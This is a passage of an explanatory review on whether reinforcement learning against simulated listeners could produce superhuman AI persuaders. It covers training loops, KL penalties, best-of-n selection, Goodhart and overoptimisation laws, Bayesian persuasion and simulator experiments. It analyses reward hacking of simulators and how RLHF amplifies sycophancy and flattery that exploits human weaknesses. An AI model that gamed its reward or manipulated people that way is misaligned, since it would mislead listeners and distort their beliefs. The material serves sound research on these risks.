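# Could reinforcement learning against simulated audiences produce narrowly superhuman persuaders?

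## What the question asks and how such training works

Persuasion training against simulated audiences is a way to make a language model more persuasive without practice on people. Developers pair the model being trained, the persuader, with a second model that simulates a human listener. They score each attempt by how far the simulated listener's position shifts, then adjust the persuader to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The open question is whether this process, run long enough, could produce a system that persuades real people better than the best human persuaders can, at least on some narrow task.

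### A training loop, step by step

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built about the simplest version of such training. Their persuader, an open model with 3 billion parameters, receives a claim from a collection of online debates and writes a message in favour of it. A listener model with 8 billion parameters reads the message and picks one of seven stances, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The reward is the change from the listener's stance before the message, so a move from 3 to 5 on the seven-point scale gives a reward of 2, and a move from 3 to 2 gives −1. An algorithm then adjusts the persuader's weights slightly to make messages like the successful ones more probable, while the listener's weights stay fixed.

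Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial, error and reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), illustrates it with a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random and learns a sensible rule because it earns points only when the room is near the target temperature. A persuader starts with a large advantage over the thermostat because it has already learned from a vast amount of human argument. RL changes which parts of that repertoire it uses.

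Real persuasion usually takes more than one message. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, extended the loop to whole conversations. In one of their test scenarios, a hospital's chief medical officer must convince Marcus Webb, head of critical care, to give up a sepsis protocol he helped pioneer. The persuader cannot see the instructions given to the model playing Webb, which say that he is hiding two complications, doubts the officer's goodwill, and will escalate at any hint of an administrative motive.

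After each of the persuadee's replies, the software copies the conversation and, in the copy, asks the persuadee three yes/no questions, such as whether it is now more open to the proposal than before. For each question, it subtracts the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes". It then averages the three results and discards the copy. The persuader's reward for the turn is half the change in that average since the previous turn. Using the level instead of the change would reward the persuader for goodwill it did not create. The final decision adds 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for a refusal, and a separate judge model adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the quality of the strategy. The algorithm runs each scenario four times, compares the four conversations, and shifts the persuader towards what it did in the better ones.

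### The objective, and a shortcut

Most training of this kind maximises some version of one expression:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the situation (the claim and the conversation so far), $y$ is the persuader's reply, $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the persuader and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started as. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the persuader's outputs have moved from those of the original model. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. As Lambert explains, a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point, which leaves it less freedom to change in ways that increase reward.

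*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives the standard reason for the penalty, which is that a model trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit the errors in that reward. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 and Cheng and You set it to 0.001, though the two figures are hard to compare because the rewards differ in scale. At either value, the penalty limits how far the model moves from the original, but not in which direction. A better argument and a phrase that happens to exploit a flaw in the simulator receive the same penalty if they are equally far from what the original model would have written.

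Developers can also use a reward without RL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats best-of-n selection as the main alternative, in which the developer draws $n$ candidate replies, scores them, and sends the highest-scoring one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this in live political conversations, choosing among at least 12 candidates at every turn. The persuader's weights don't change, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that $n$ alone is enough to calculate the KL distance from the original model. The difference matters for superhuman skill because best-of-n can only pick a reply the model already had a fair chance of producing, while RL can, over many updates, make a reply common that the original model would almost never have produced.

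### Why use simulators at all

The obvious reason to train against simulated audiences is to save money, but the savings may be smaller than they seem. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, estimated that $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute chats with people paid $20 an hour, or a little over $3 a chat. Liu and colleagues trained the persuader they released for 60 updates of 64 conversations each. At Barnes's rate, the same 3,840 conversations with people would cost about $13,000.

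Time and repetition are harder problems. Each update needs fresh conversations with the current version of the persuader, so a human version of that run would mean recruiting 60 successive waves of participants. The algorithm also needs several conversations with the same listener from the same starting point, but a person would remember the first attempt during the second. Researchers then repeat the whole run for every variation in the reward they want to test. Costs also rise at larger scale. Lambert puts serious collection of human preference data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to build the model that scored their candidate replies. At their average of nine minutes each, that is about 8,400 hours of people talking to a chatbot.

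Persuasion also has no automatic check. RL has been especially effective where such checks exist, as in programming, where unit tests (small programs) can confirm whether generated code works. Only the person who received a message can report whether it changed their mind, and their report is an imperfect guide. Barnes points out that an opinion given right after a chat is a short-term signal, and that people do not always believe what they say they believe. So even a training run with real people in every conversation would optimise a proxy for persuasion.

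### Four kinds of simulated audience

Researchers have built stand-ins for human reactions from quite different materials.

| Simulated audience | Built from | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Recorded human reactions to earlier messages or replies | A score for a new message or reply |
| Role-playing language model | A general-purpose model plus a written character | Replies in character, a stance or a decision |
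| Fitted model of choice | A formula whose parameters researchers estimate from people's past choices | A probability for each option |
| Simulated judge or opponent | A general-purpose model plus the rules of a contest | A verdict with reasons, or counter-arguments |

A reward model has the most direct tie to people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one on real participants' changes of opinion to predict belief change from the conversation so far. Its weakness is that it has little relevant data when the persuader tries something no participant encountered.

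Role-playing models can respond to anything, but their reactions may not be based on recorded human behaviour. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, a language model wrote the characters, and the researchers did not check them with a human agreement study. The choice of reward also matters. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) combines the simulated user's intent, the donation and a signal for later changes of mind into its reward, so a "yes" that the user soon takes back earns less.

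Fitted models of choice come from economics and psychology. The simplest theoretical listener is a perfect reasoner. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) includes a prompt for one that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. People don't reliably do either. A fitted model instead uses parameters estimated from people's actual choices, which ties it to evidence but usually limits it to a small set of options.

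A judge's verdict is the reward signal least tied to anyone's beliefs. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, a debating system built from prompted language models without RL. At the end of each round, a judge model reads the full transcript and names a winner. The verdict is based on who argued better under the rules of competitive debate, so a persuader trained on such verdicts would learn to win debates. The verdicts would not show how much that skill helps in persuading an undecided voter.

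### Measuring persuasion, and what "narrowly superhuman" requires

The standard way to measure persuasion in people is a randomised comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues asked UK adults how far they agreed with a political statement on a 0–100 scale, randomly assigned some of them to a persuasive conversation, and asked again. The persuasive effect is the treated group's average final answer minus that of a control group that had no such conversation. If the treated group averages 58 and the control group 50, the effect is 8 percentage points (pp). The control group is needed because answers drift between surveys even when nobody tries to persuade the respondent. The reward in a typical training loop differs slightly because it is only the before-and-after change, with no control group subtracted.

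"Narrowly superhuman" means better than the best available human persuaders at one specified task, with no claim about other abilities. The term is only meaningful if we know which people the system was compared with, because beating a paid survey-taker who typed a few paragraphs is a much weaker result than beating a champion debater or a professional canvasser.

The medium alone can decide the result of a comparison between AI and human persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared typed chatbot conversations of up to 500 seconds with a 30–60 second video of a human advocate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. If a chatbot is more persuasive than a video, much of its lead may come from the back-and-forth,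 which a human advocate would also have on a live call.

Whether a time limit favours the model or the human persuader depends on its length. A short typed exchange suits a model because it can produce a paragraph of statistics in seconds. Barnes's examples of strong human influence, such as an opinionated spouse, involve years of contact.

The specification should also include the outcome being measured. Moving a slider on a survey takes little effort. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured petition signing as well as attitudes, against a control group that chatted about neutral subjects such as recycling. A persuader could lead on one of these outcomes and trail on the other. The specification should include duration for a similar reason. One month after talking to GPT-4o, the participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted showed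 between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

The definition here is about skill per encounter, not reach. A system no better than an ordinary canvasser could still have enormous influence by holding a million conversations at once, and Barnes thought the shortage of time for personal interaction was a main constraint on persuasion at the time.

### Four links in a "yes"

To show that simulated training can produce a narrowly superhuman persuader, the evidence has to support four links.

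1. The persuader improves against the simulator it trained on. This is the easiest to show, since the training directly optimises it.
2. It also improves against simulators it never met. That would rule out tricks that work on a single model, though it leaves open tricks that work on language models in general.
3. It improves with people. The share of the simulated gain that survives is the sim-to-real transfer, and it could be anything from nearly all to less than nothing.
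4. The improved persuader beats expert humans under a specified comparison.

Studies differ widely in how far along this chain they test. Liu and colleagues tested their persuader on two unfamiliar simulated listeners and ran no human evaluation, so their work bears on only the first two links. Establishing the fourth link requires a persuader that beats human experts and also does better with people than the same model did before the simulated training. Without the second comparison, a win over the experts would leave this question unanswered, because it might come entirely from the model's general training.

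### Early predictions and the evolutionary objection

The worry predates the experiments. In *Persuasion Tools*, a LessWrong forum post labelled as speculation, Kokotajlo (2020) asked what would happen if AI-driven persuasion improved faster than people's defences against it. Kokotajlo expected progress to be gradual and the damage to collective reasoning to be real but not massive. In an essay the following year, Barnes argued that persuasion suits machine learning because it happens in short interactions and yields large volumes of feedback. Even so, Barnes gave only a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would arrive at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and called the estimates "very made-up numbers". The best-known forecast came in October 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in a post reproduced on the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive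 AI* page that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it outdid people in general intelligence.

The main sceptical argument, which Barnes also states, is evolutionary. Our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so natural selection has acted on both skills for a very long time, which it has not done for algebra. On this view, few easy improvements in persuasion should remain, and machines should overtake people at it later than in mathematics or programming.

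The objection could rest on the skill of speakers or the resistance of listeners. Selection may have made human speakers so good that the best are already close to the limit. It may also have made listeners wary, which would keep the limit itself low, and a "superhuman" persuader might then lead by only a few points. Both seem plausible. But selection acted on face-to-face conversation, not on the ability to recall relevant facts almost instantly on any of 700 political issues, which Hackenburg and colleagues think could let AI surpass even elite persuaders. AI systems have since beaten expert persuaders in controlled contests, so the objection cannot hold for every task.

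A language model playing a sceptical doctor has no evolved wariness, only what its training text and prompt supply. Liu and colleagues had to write resistance into their simulated persuadees by hand, including a rule that a persuadee becomes permanently immune to any tactic the persuader repeats more than twice without progress. If designers leave out a defence that real people have, a persuader can earn reward in training with an approach that would fail on a person.

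## Theory: what optimising against an imperfect model of people can achieve

A persuader trained in simulation learns to produce whatever its simulated audience rewards, including messages that would not persuade a real person. How much this weakens its effect on real people depends on the size and shape of the simulator's errors. A small statistical model can show why.

### Selecting the best of n messages

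Suppose a persuader drafts $n$ messages on one issue and a simulated audience scores each one. Let $T$ be a message's true effect on people, relative to the average message the persuader writes, and let $E$ be the simulator's error, so that the score is $S = T + E$. Assume that $T$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{error}}$. The standard deviation of the scores is then $\sigma_{\text{score}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}$.

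A message with a high score has probably had some luck. Among messages that score $s$, the average true effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{score}}^2}\, s$$

The highest of $n$ scores is on average $\sigma_{\text{score}}\, m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Substituting that for $s$ gives the true effect of the message the developer picks:

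$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{picked}}] = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{score}}}\, m_n$$

In a toy example with invented numbers, true effects vary between messages with a standard deviation of 3 pp, the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 4 pp, and $n$ is 12, the minimum number of candidates in Hackenburg and colleagues' live conversations. Then $\sigma_{\text{score}}$ is 5 pp and $m_{12}$ is about 1.63. The simulator predicts that the message it selects will move people about 8.1 pp more than the average message, but the true gain is about 2.9 pp. With a perfect simulator, the gain would be about 4.9 pp.

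*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this shortfall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value. In the toy model, the gain with real people is 36% of the predicted gain whether $n$ is 12 or 12,000, so more selection always helps. It helps slowly, because $m_n$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \log n}$. Going from 12 candidates to 1,000 only doubles the gain.

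The gain also scales with $\sigma_{\text{true}}$. If the messages a model tends to write are all about equally persuasive, selecting among them gains little even with a perfect simulator, and further progress requires a model that writes different messages.

### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large. Suppose the toy simulator also has a single flaw. One message in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the simulator report a 50-point shift whatever the argument, but people find these messages no more persuasive than average.

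| Candidates | Predicted gain, normal errors | Real gain, normal errors | Predicted gain, with the flaw | Real gain, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.1 pp | 2.9 pp | 8.6 pp | 2.9 pp |
| 100 | 12.5 pp | 4.5 pp | 16.1 pp | 4.1 pp |
| 1,000 | 16.2 pp | 5.8 pp | 37.6 pp | 2.1 pp |
| 5,000 | 18.4 pp | 6.6 pp | 49.8 pp | under 0.1 pp |

The flaw hardly matters with 12 candidates, because a flawed message rarely turns up. A pool of 5,000 almost certainly contains one, and it always gets the highest score. As the pool grows, the simulator's score keeps rising, but the real gain rises only to a peak and then falls to nothing.

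Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a value $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. If the simulator's error is independent of the true effect and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the developer insists on ever higher scores, the average true effect of the chosen outputs falls back to that of outputs chosen at random. If the error instead has light tails and true effects have no upper limit, the average true effect grows without bound, but this can't happen in persuasion because agreement can't exceed 100.

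The same paper shows that a KL penalty gives no protection against heavy tails. If the original model writes some bizarre reply once in a million conversations, and the simulator gives that reply a score of 10,000, then a persuader that writes it once in a thousand conversations raises its average reward by about 10. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.006 nats, so by the penalty's measure the two models are almost identical.

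Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such heavy tails. They sampled tens of thousands of texts, plotted the scores two open reward models gave them, and then searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed. Using the best sequence from the search 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats of divergence and added less than 0.03 to the average reward. This is reassuring about those two models, but neither was playing the role of a person being persuaded, and the search may have missed some flaws.

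A bounded reward rules out the strict form of the catastrophic case, and many persuasion rewards are bounded. Cheng and You's listener, for example, can move by at most six steps. But bounds don't help much if they are wide compared with what real arguments achieve. The flaw in the table ruins the selection without ever producing a score above 50.

The weakest assumption here is that the simulator's error is independent of the true goal, because its errors probably cluster around particular tactics. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error have light tails. They also constructed a case, with heavy tails only in the error, in which further optimisation makes the true outcome worse.

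### The overoptimisation laws

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the score from the large one, which they called the gold score.

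With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the original model, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each set-up, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for RL. The researchers fitted the best-of-$n$ formula on data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then correctly predicted the curve up to $n = 60{,}000$.

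The two terms match the two toy models fairly well. With normal errors, the gain grows almost in proportion to $d$, so $\alpha$ reflects the ordinary winner's curse. The researchers attribute most of the $\beta$ term to failures far from the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model learned almost nothing.

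RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same score, so the same KL distance represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. When the researchers compared the methods by the small model's score instead, RL peaked at a higher gold score. This matters for superhuman persuasion because it suggests that RL can get more real improvement from the same flawed judge before the gold score starts to fall.

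These results are for GPT-3-era models following general instructions, and they were published with a warning that the laws might break down once models could deliberately manipulate the judge. Later work has kept the shape of the curve but changed some of the lessons. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under conditions best-of-$n$ satisfies, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If a developer sees no decline, there may be none to come, or the true reward may not have peaked yet.

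The 2022 paper had no clean law for the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. They modelled the task as choosing among normal draws using $M$ pairwise comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, and proved that the true gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among possible responses and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The $\min$ means that extra optimisation is wasted when data is the bottleneck, and extra data is wasted when the KL budget is.

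Because the cap on the gain depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, collecting more data raises it only slightly. With $\sigma = 3$ pp again, a generous $p = 1$ and an ample KL budget, the cap is 14.4 pp for 50,000 comparisons and 15.8 pp for 500,000. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, the predicted form explained about 95% or more of the variation in peak gains. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in several settings, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. The theory also assumes a fixed pool of comparisons collected in advance, whereas a role-playing language model draws on its pretraining text and has no obvious $M$.

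Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a more accurate judge does not always train a better writer, which complicates the choice of simulator. They trained language models to judge short stories, then trained story-writing models against those judges, using a larger model as the gold standard. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the larger model more often on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, writers trained against judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak score from the larger model. Within one training run, a judge produced better writers when its accuracy was 79.2% than it did later, when its accuracy had risen to 82.3%.

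A simulated audience that predicts reactions to existing messages very accurately could therefore be worse for training than a less accurate one, because training soon produces messages unlike those used to test its accuracy. However, all the models in that study came from one family, and a follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive (42 wins in 80 comparisons).

### Flaws of the simulator and flaws of people

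All of these results use a "true" reward from a model or a formula, so any gap between the two scores counts as error. But in persuasion, some of a simulator's departures from good reasoning may accurately reflect how people respond.

A persuader might discover two tactics in training that both raise the simulated reward. One is to repeat a stock phrase such as "studies conclusively confirm", which makes the listener model agree because similar phrases preceded agreement in its training text. The other is to flatter the listener, which makes the model agree because people often do when flattered. Only the flattery is likely to work on real people.

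Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed a case of the second kind. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. They assumed a reward model that has learned human preferences perfectly, from unlimited data, so that nothing is left of the simulator's own errors. For the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty, the change in any behaviour $g$ is then

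$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\ e^{\lambda r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\lambda r}\right]}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of optimisation. If a behaviour tends to go with high reward in the original model's outputs, training makes it more common. Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its replies, and the weight $e^{\lambda r}$ is on average three times as large for flattering replies as for the rest. After training it flatters in 43% of them. A mild human preference becomes a strong habit of the model without any mistake by the reward model.

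The researchers also tested real reward models. For each question in which a user had signalled a false belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. Best-of-$n$ selection then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the formula predicts. Sycophancy involves pleasing people rather than changing their minds, but the same mathematics applies to any tactic that the simulated audience rewards.

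This makes "reward hacking" an ambiguous term for persuasion. It means raising the reward in ways that do not serve the goal, so what counts as a hack depends on the goal. If a developer wants to change minds by any means, flattery that works on people is a success and only the stock phrase is a hack. If the developer wants people to end up with well-founded beliefs, both are hacks, and flattery is more dangerous because it works on real people. The definition of "narrowly superhuman" used here fully counts effects that come from exploiting human weaknesses.

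A simulator can also lack a weakness that people have. The persuader then never earns a reward for exploiting that weakness and probably never learns to, so it ends up less persuasive than it could have been.

### The ceiling a listener sets

Listeners, as well as the simulator, limit what a persuader can achieve, and for a perfectly rational listener we can calculate that limit. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. The judge starts with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report its result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

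Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If an investigation reveals the truth, the judge convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. It flags $0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7 = 0.6$ of all defendants. Half of those flagged are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

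However skilled the persuader, a rational judge will convict in at most 60% of cases. Evidence may raise or lower a rational listener's belief, but on average the belief afterwards must equal the starting belief, here 0.3. If the judge reached 0.5 in more than 60% of cases, the average would exceed 0.3. In general the ceiling is the starting probability divided by the threshold, so a judge who starts at 0.1 convicts at most 20% of the time. Some researchers have used games of this type to train persuaders with RL.

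The rule is even stricter when persuasion is measured by average belief. Suppose listeners reasoned like the judge, and their answers on a 0–100 agreement scale were probabilities. If a persuader argued for randomly assigned sides of many issues, the average movement towards its side would be zero, because the listeners would know that it picks facts to suit its side and would discount them accordingly. Experiments do find consistent movement, so real listeners must differ from the judge in some way that affects the result.

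Real persuasion differs from the judge's case in several ways. Most listeners do not know how a persuader chose its evidence. Someone who takes ten hand-picked facts for a fair sample can be led well past the rational ceiling without a single false statement. A chatbot also has no legal duty to report honestly. The ceiling rises further if people believe what it makes up, but it may have no influence if they expect inventions and ignore everything it says. Flattery, sympathy and social pressure can also change what people want, whereas the judge's threshold stays fixed.

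Other departures make the persuader's job harder. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants, not what the judge believes at the start. With a conviction threshold of 0.5, anywhere from 20% to almost 70% of defendants could be guilty, so the prosecutor cannot tell how much doubt to overcome. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (2022) studies a listener who updates correctly but chooses with some randomness. Such a judge convicts only half the time at exactly 0.5, which undermines a strategy that raises the judge's belief only to the threshold.

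Massicot and Langbort (2022), in *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion*, found that a sender who knows only that the listener is nearly rational shares less information as the listener departs further from Bayes' rule, which leaves the listener worse off. Theory therefore gives no single ceiling for human listeners. The 60% limit applies to honest evidence shown to someone who understands exactly where it came from, and much of the potential for superhuman persuasion lies outside those conditions.

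### What delays overoptimisation

Averaging several simulators cancels the errors they do not share. In the toy example, one simulator yields a real gain of 2.9 pp from 12 candidates. Four simulators with independent errors would raise it to 4.1 pp. If half of the error variance is common to all of them, four would yield 3.4 pp and an unlimited number only 3.6 pp. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble with a shared bias converges on the policy that the bias favours.

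*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. By that logic, a panel of fifty characters played by one language model is a weak ensemble, because they all share the same weights. Even a more varied ensemble would not stop a persuader from learning to exploit a real human weakness that every member reproduces accurately.

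In the OpenAI experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, because the gold score depended on how far the model had moved and not on the size of the penalty. Too strong a penalty can also stop improvement too early. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the equivalent setting fifty-fold, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 points on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players. Aouad and colleagues' bound suggests letting the KL budget, the limit on how far the model may move, grow with the logarithm of the amount of human data.

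Other methods reduce the risk of relying on the top score. A developer can choose among candidates at random, giving higher-scoring ones better odds, and Khalaf and colleagues give an algorithm for tuning this kind of selection. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found only a modest benefit from such selection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of candidates that are unusual inputs for the reward model. On a set of school mathematics problems, this method's accuracy kept improving with more candidates, while the accuracy of ordinary best-of-$n$ rose and then fell.

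A strong enough penalty on novelty would screen out superhuman persuasion tactics along with tactics that work only on the simulator, because both would differ from the human conversations used to build it. Only tests on people could distinguish the two.

Fresh human data provides such tests. The developer trains for a while, shows the new messages to people, retrains the simulator on their reactions and continues. If the constants in the RL law stay the same from round to round, splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds, again with a large model in place of people. Overoptimisation shrank, but some remained in every variant, and most methods gained little after the third round.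 Keeping the data from all earlier rounds worked best.

Fresh data solves only part of the problem for a developer who wants accurate advice. It removes tactics that fool only the simulator, but it keeps or even sharpens tactics that exploit people, because the data consists of people's reactions. As the simulator improves this way, more of the gains from training against it should carry over to a real audience, for good and bad tactics alike.

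In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested the value of human data for user simulators, though they studied helpful assistants, not persuaders. They trained copies of one assistant with RL against different simulated users and asked 283 people to compare the results. The copy trained against a model role-playing as a user earned higher rewards in simulation but won only 51% of comparisons with the untrained original, no better than chance. The copy trained against a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%. Using a larger fine-tuned simulator improved results on a benchmark of real users' requests, but using a larger role-playing model did not.

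## Training experiments scored by simulated listeners

A persuader could earn higher rewards in simulation without doing any better with people, as happened with one of the assistants that Suh and colleagues trained. An experiment that uses language models as listeners in both training and testing would not detect this. Such experiments can show whether RL makes a persuader more effective in simulation, and whether the improvement holds with a different simulated listener. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained small persuaders to anticipate objections. The table compares their experiment with four others.

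| Study | Persuader | Listener in training | Algorithm | Listeners in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and You | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | PPO, GRPO | The same, plus Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | The same, plus four others |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | A variant of GRPO | The same, plus GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
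| *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* | Three models with 7–8 billion parameters | GPT-5-mini | GRPO | GPT-5-mini with different instructions |
| *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* | A network that picks a strategy for each turn | Mistral-7B | D3QN | Mistral-7B |

The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) compares the reward for each attempt with the reward a second network predicted. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does not use a second network for this and instead compares the rewards for several attempts at the same task.

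### Arguments about contested claims

Cheng and You trained their persuader on about 2,700 claims and tested it on 475. After three rounds of conversation, the listeners had moved this far on the seven-point scale:

| Listener | Untrained persuader | After PPO | After GRPO | DeepSeek-R1, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 | 1.81 |
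| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

The improvement carried over to both listeners that weren't used in training, and it was larger with Mistral than with the training listener. DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters and no special training in persuasion, still moved every listener further. Its lead came mostly from exchanging several messages with the listener. When each persuader could send only one message, the PPO version moved Mistral by 1.45 points and Qwen by 0.71, and DeepSeek-R1 moved them by 1.48 and 0.71.

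The choice of listener affected the results far more than training did. The same untrained persuader moved Mistral by 1.34 points and Llama by 0.21, whereas training never added more than 0.33. If both models are meant to simulate the same public, at least one of them must be far more or far less persuadable than that public.

Cheng and You also asked 45 people to review 149 transcripts, and the reviewers generally found the listener's changes of stance reasonable. But DeepSeek-R1, not the trained persuader, had written the arguments in those transcripts, and the reviewers were judging a model's reactions instead of reporting their own.

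Han and colleagues used a similar task with a more careful reward. Language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, so the software asks the persuadee about both and combines the answers into one agreement score $S$ between 0 and 1. The reward for a turn is the change in $S$ divided by the room that was left for it:

$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{1 - S_{\text{before}}} & \text{if agreement rose or stayed the same} \\[2ex] \dfrac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{before}}} & \text{if it fell} \end{cases}$$

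A rise from 0.25 to 0.375 earns a reward of 0.17, while an equal rise from 0.75 to 0.875 earns 0.5, on the assumption that the last doubts are the hardest to remove. Smaller terms penalise repetition, excess length and bad formatting.

The main addition is an estimate of what the persuadee believes. Before the conversation, the persuader lists objections an opponent might have. At each turn, a small classifier reads the conversation and estimates how strongly the persuadee agrees with three of these objections, and the software adds the estimates to the persuader's prompt. The classifier, trained on about 25,000 records of Qwen2.5-7B's reactions, chose the right level of agreement on a five-point scale 60% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o.

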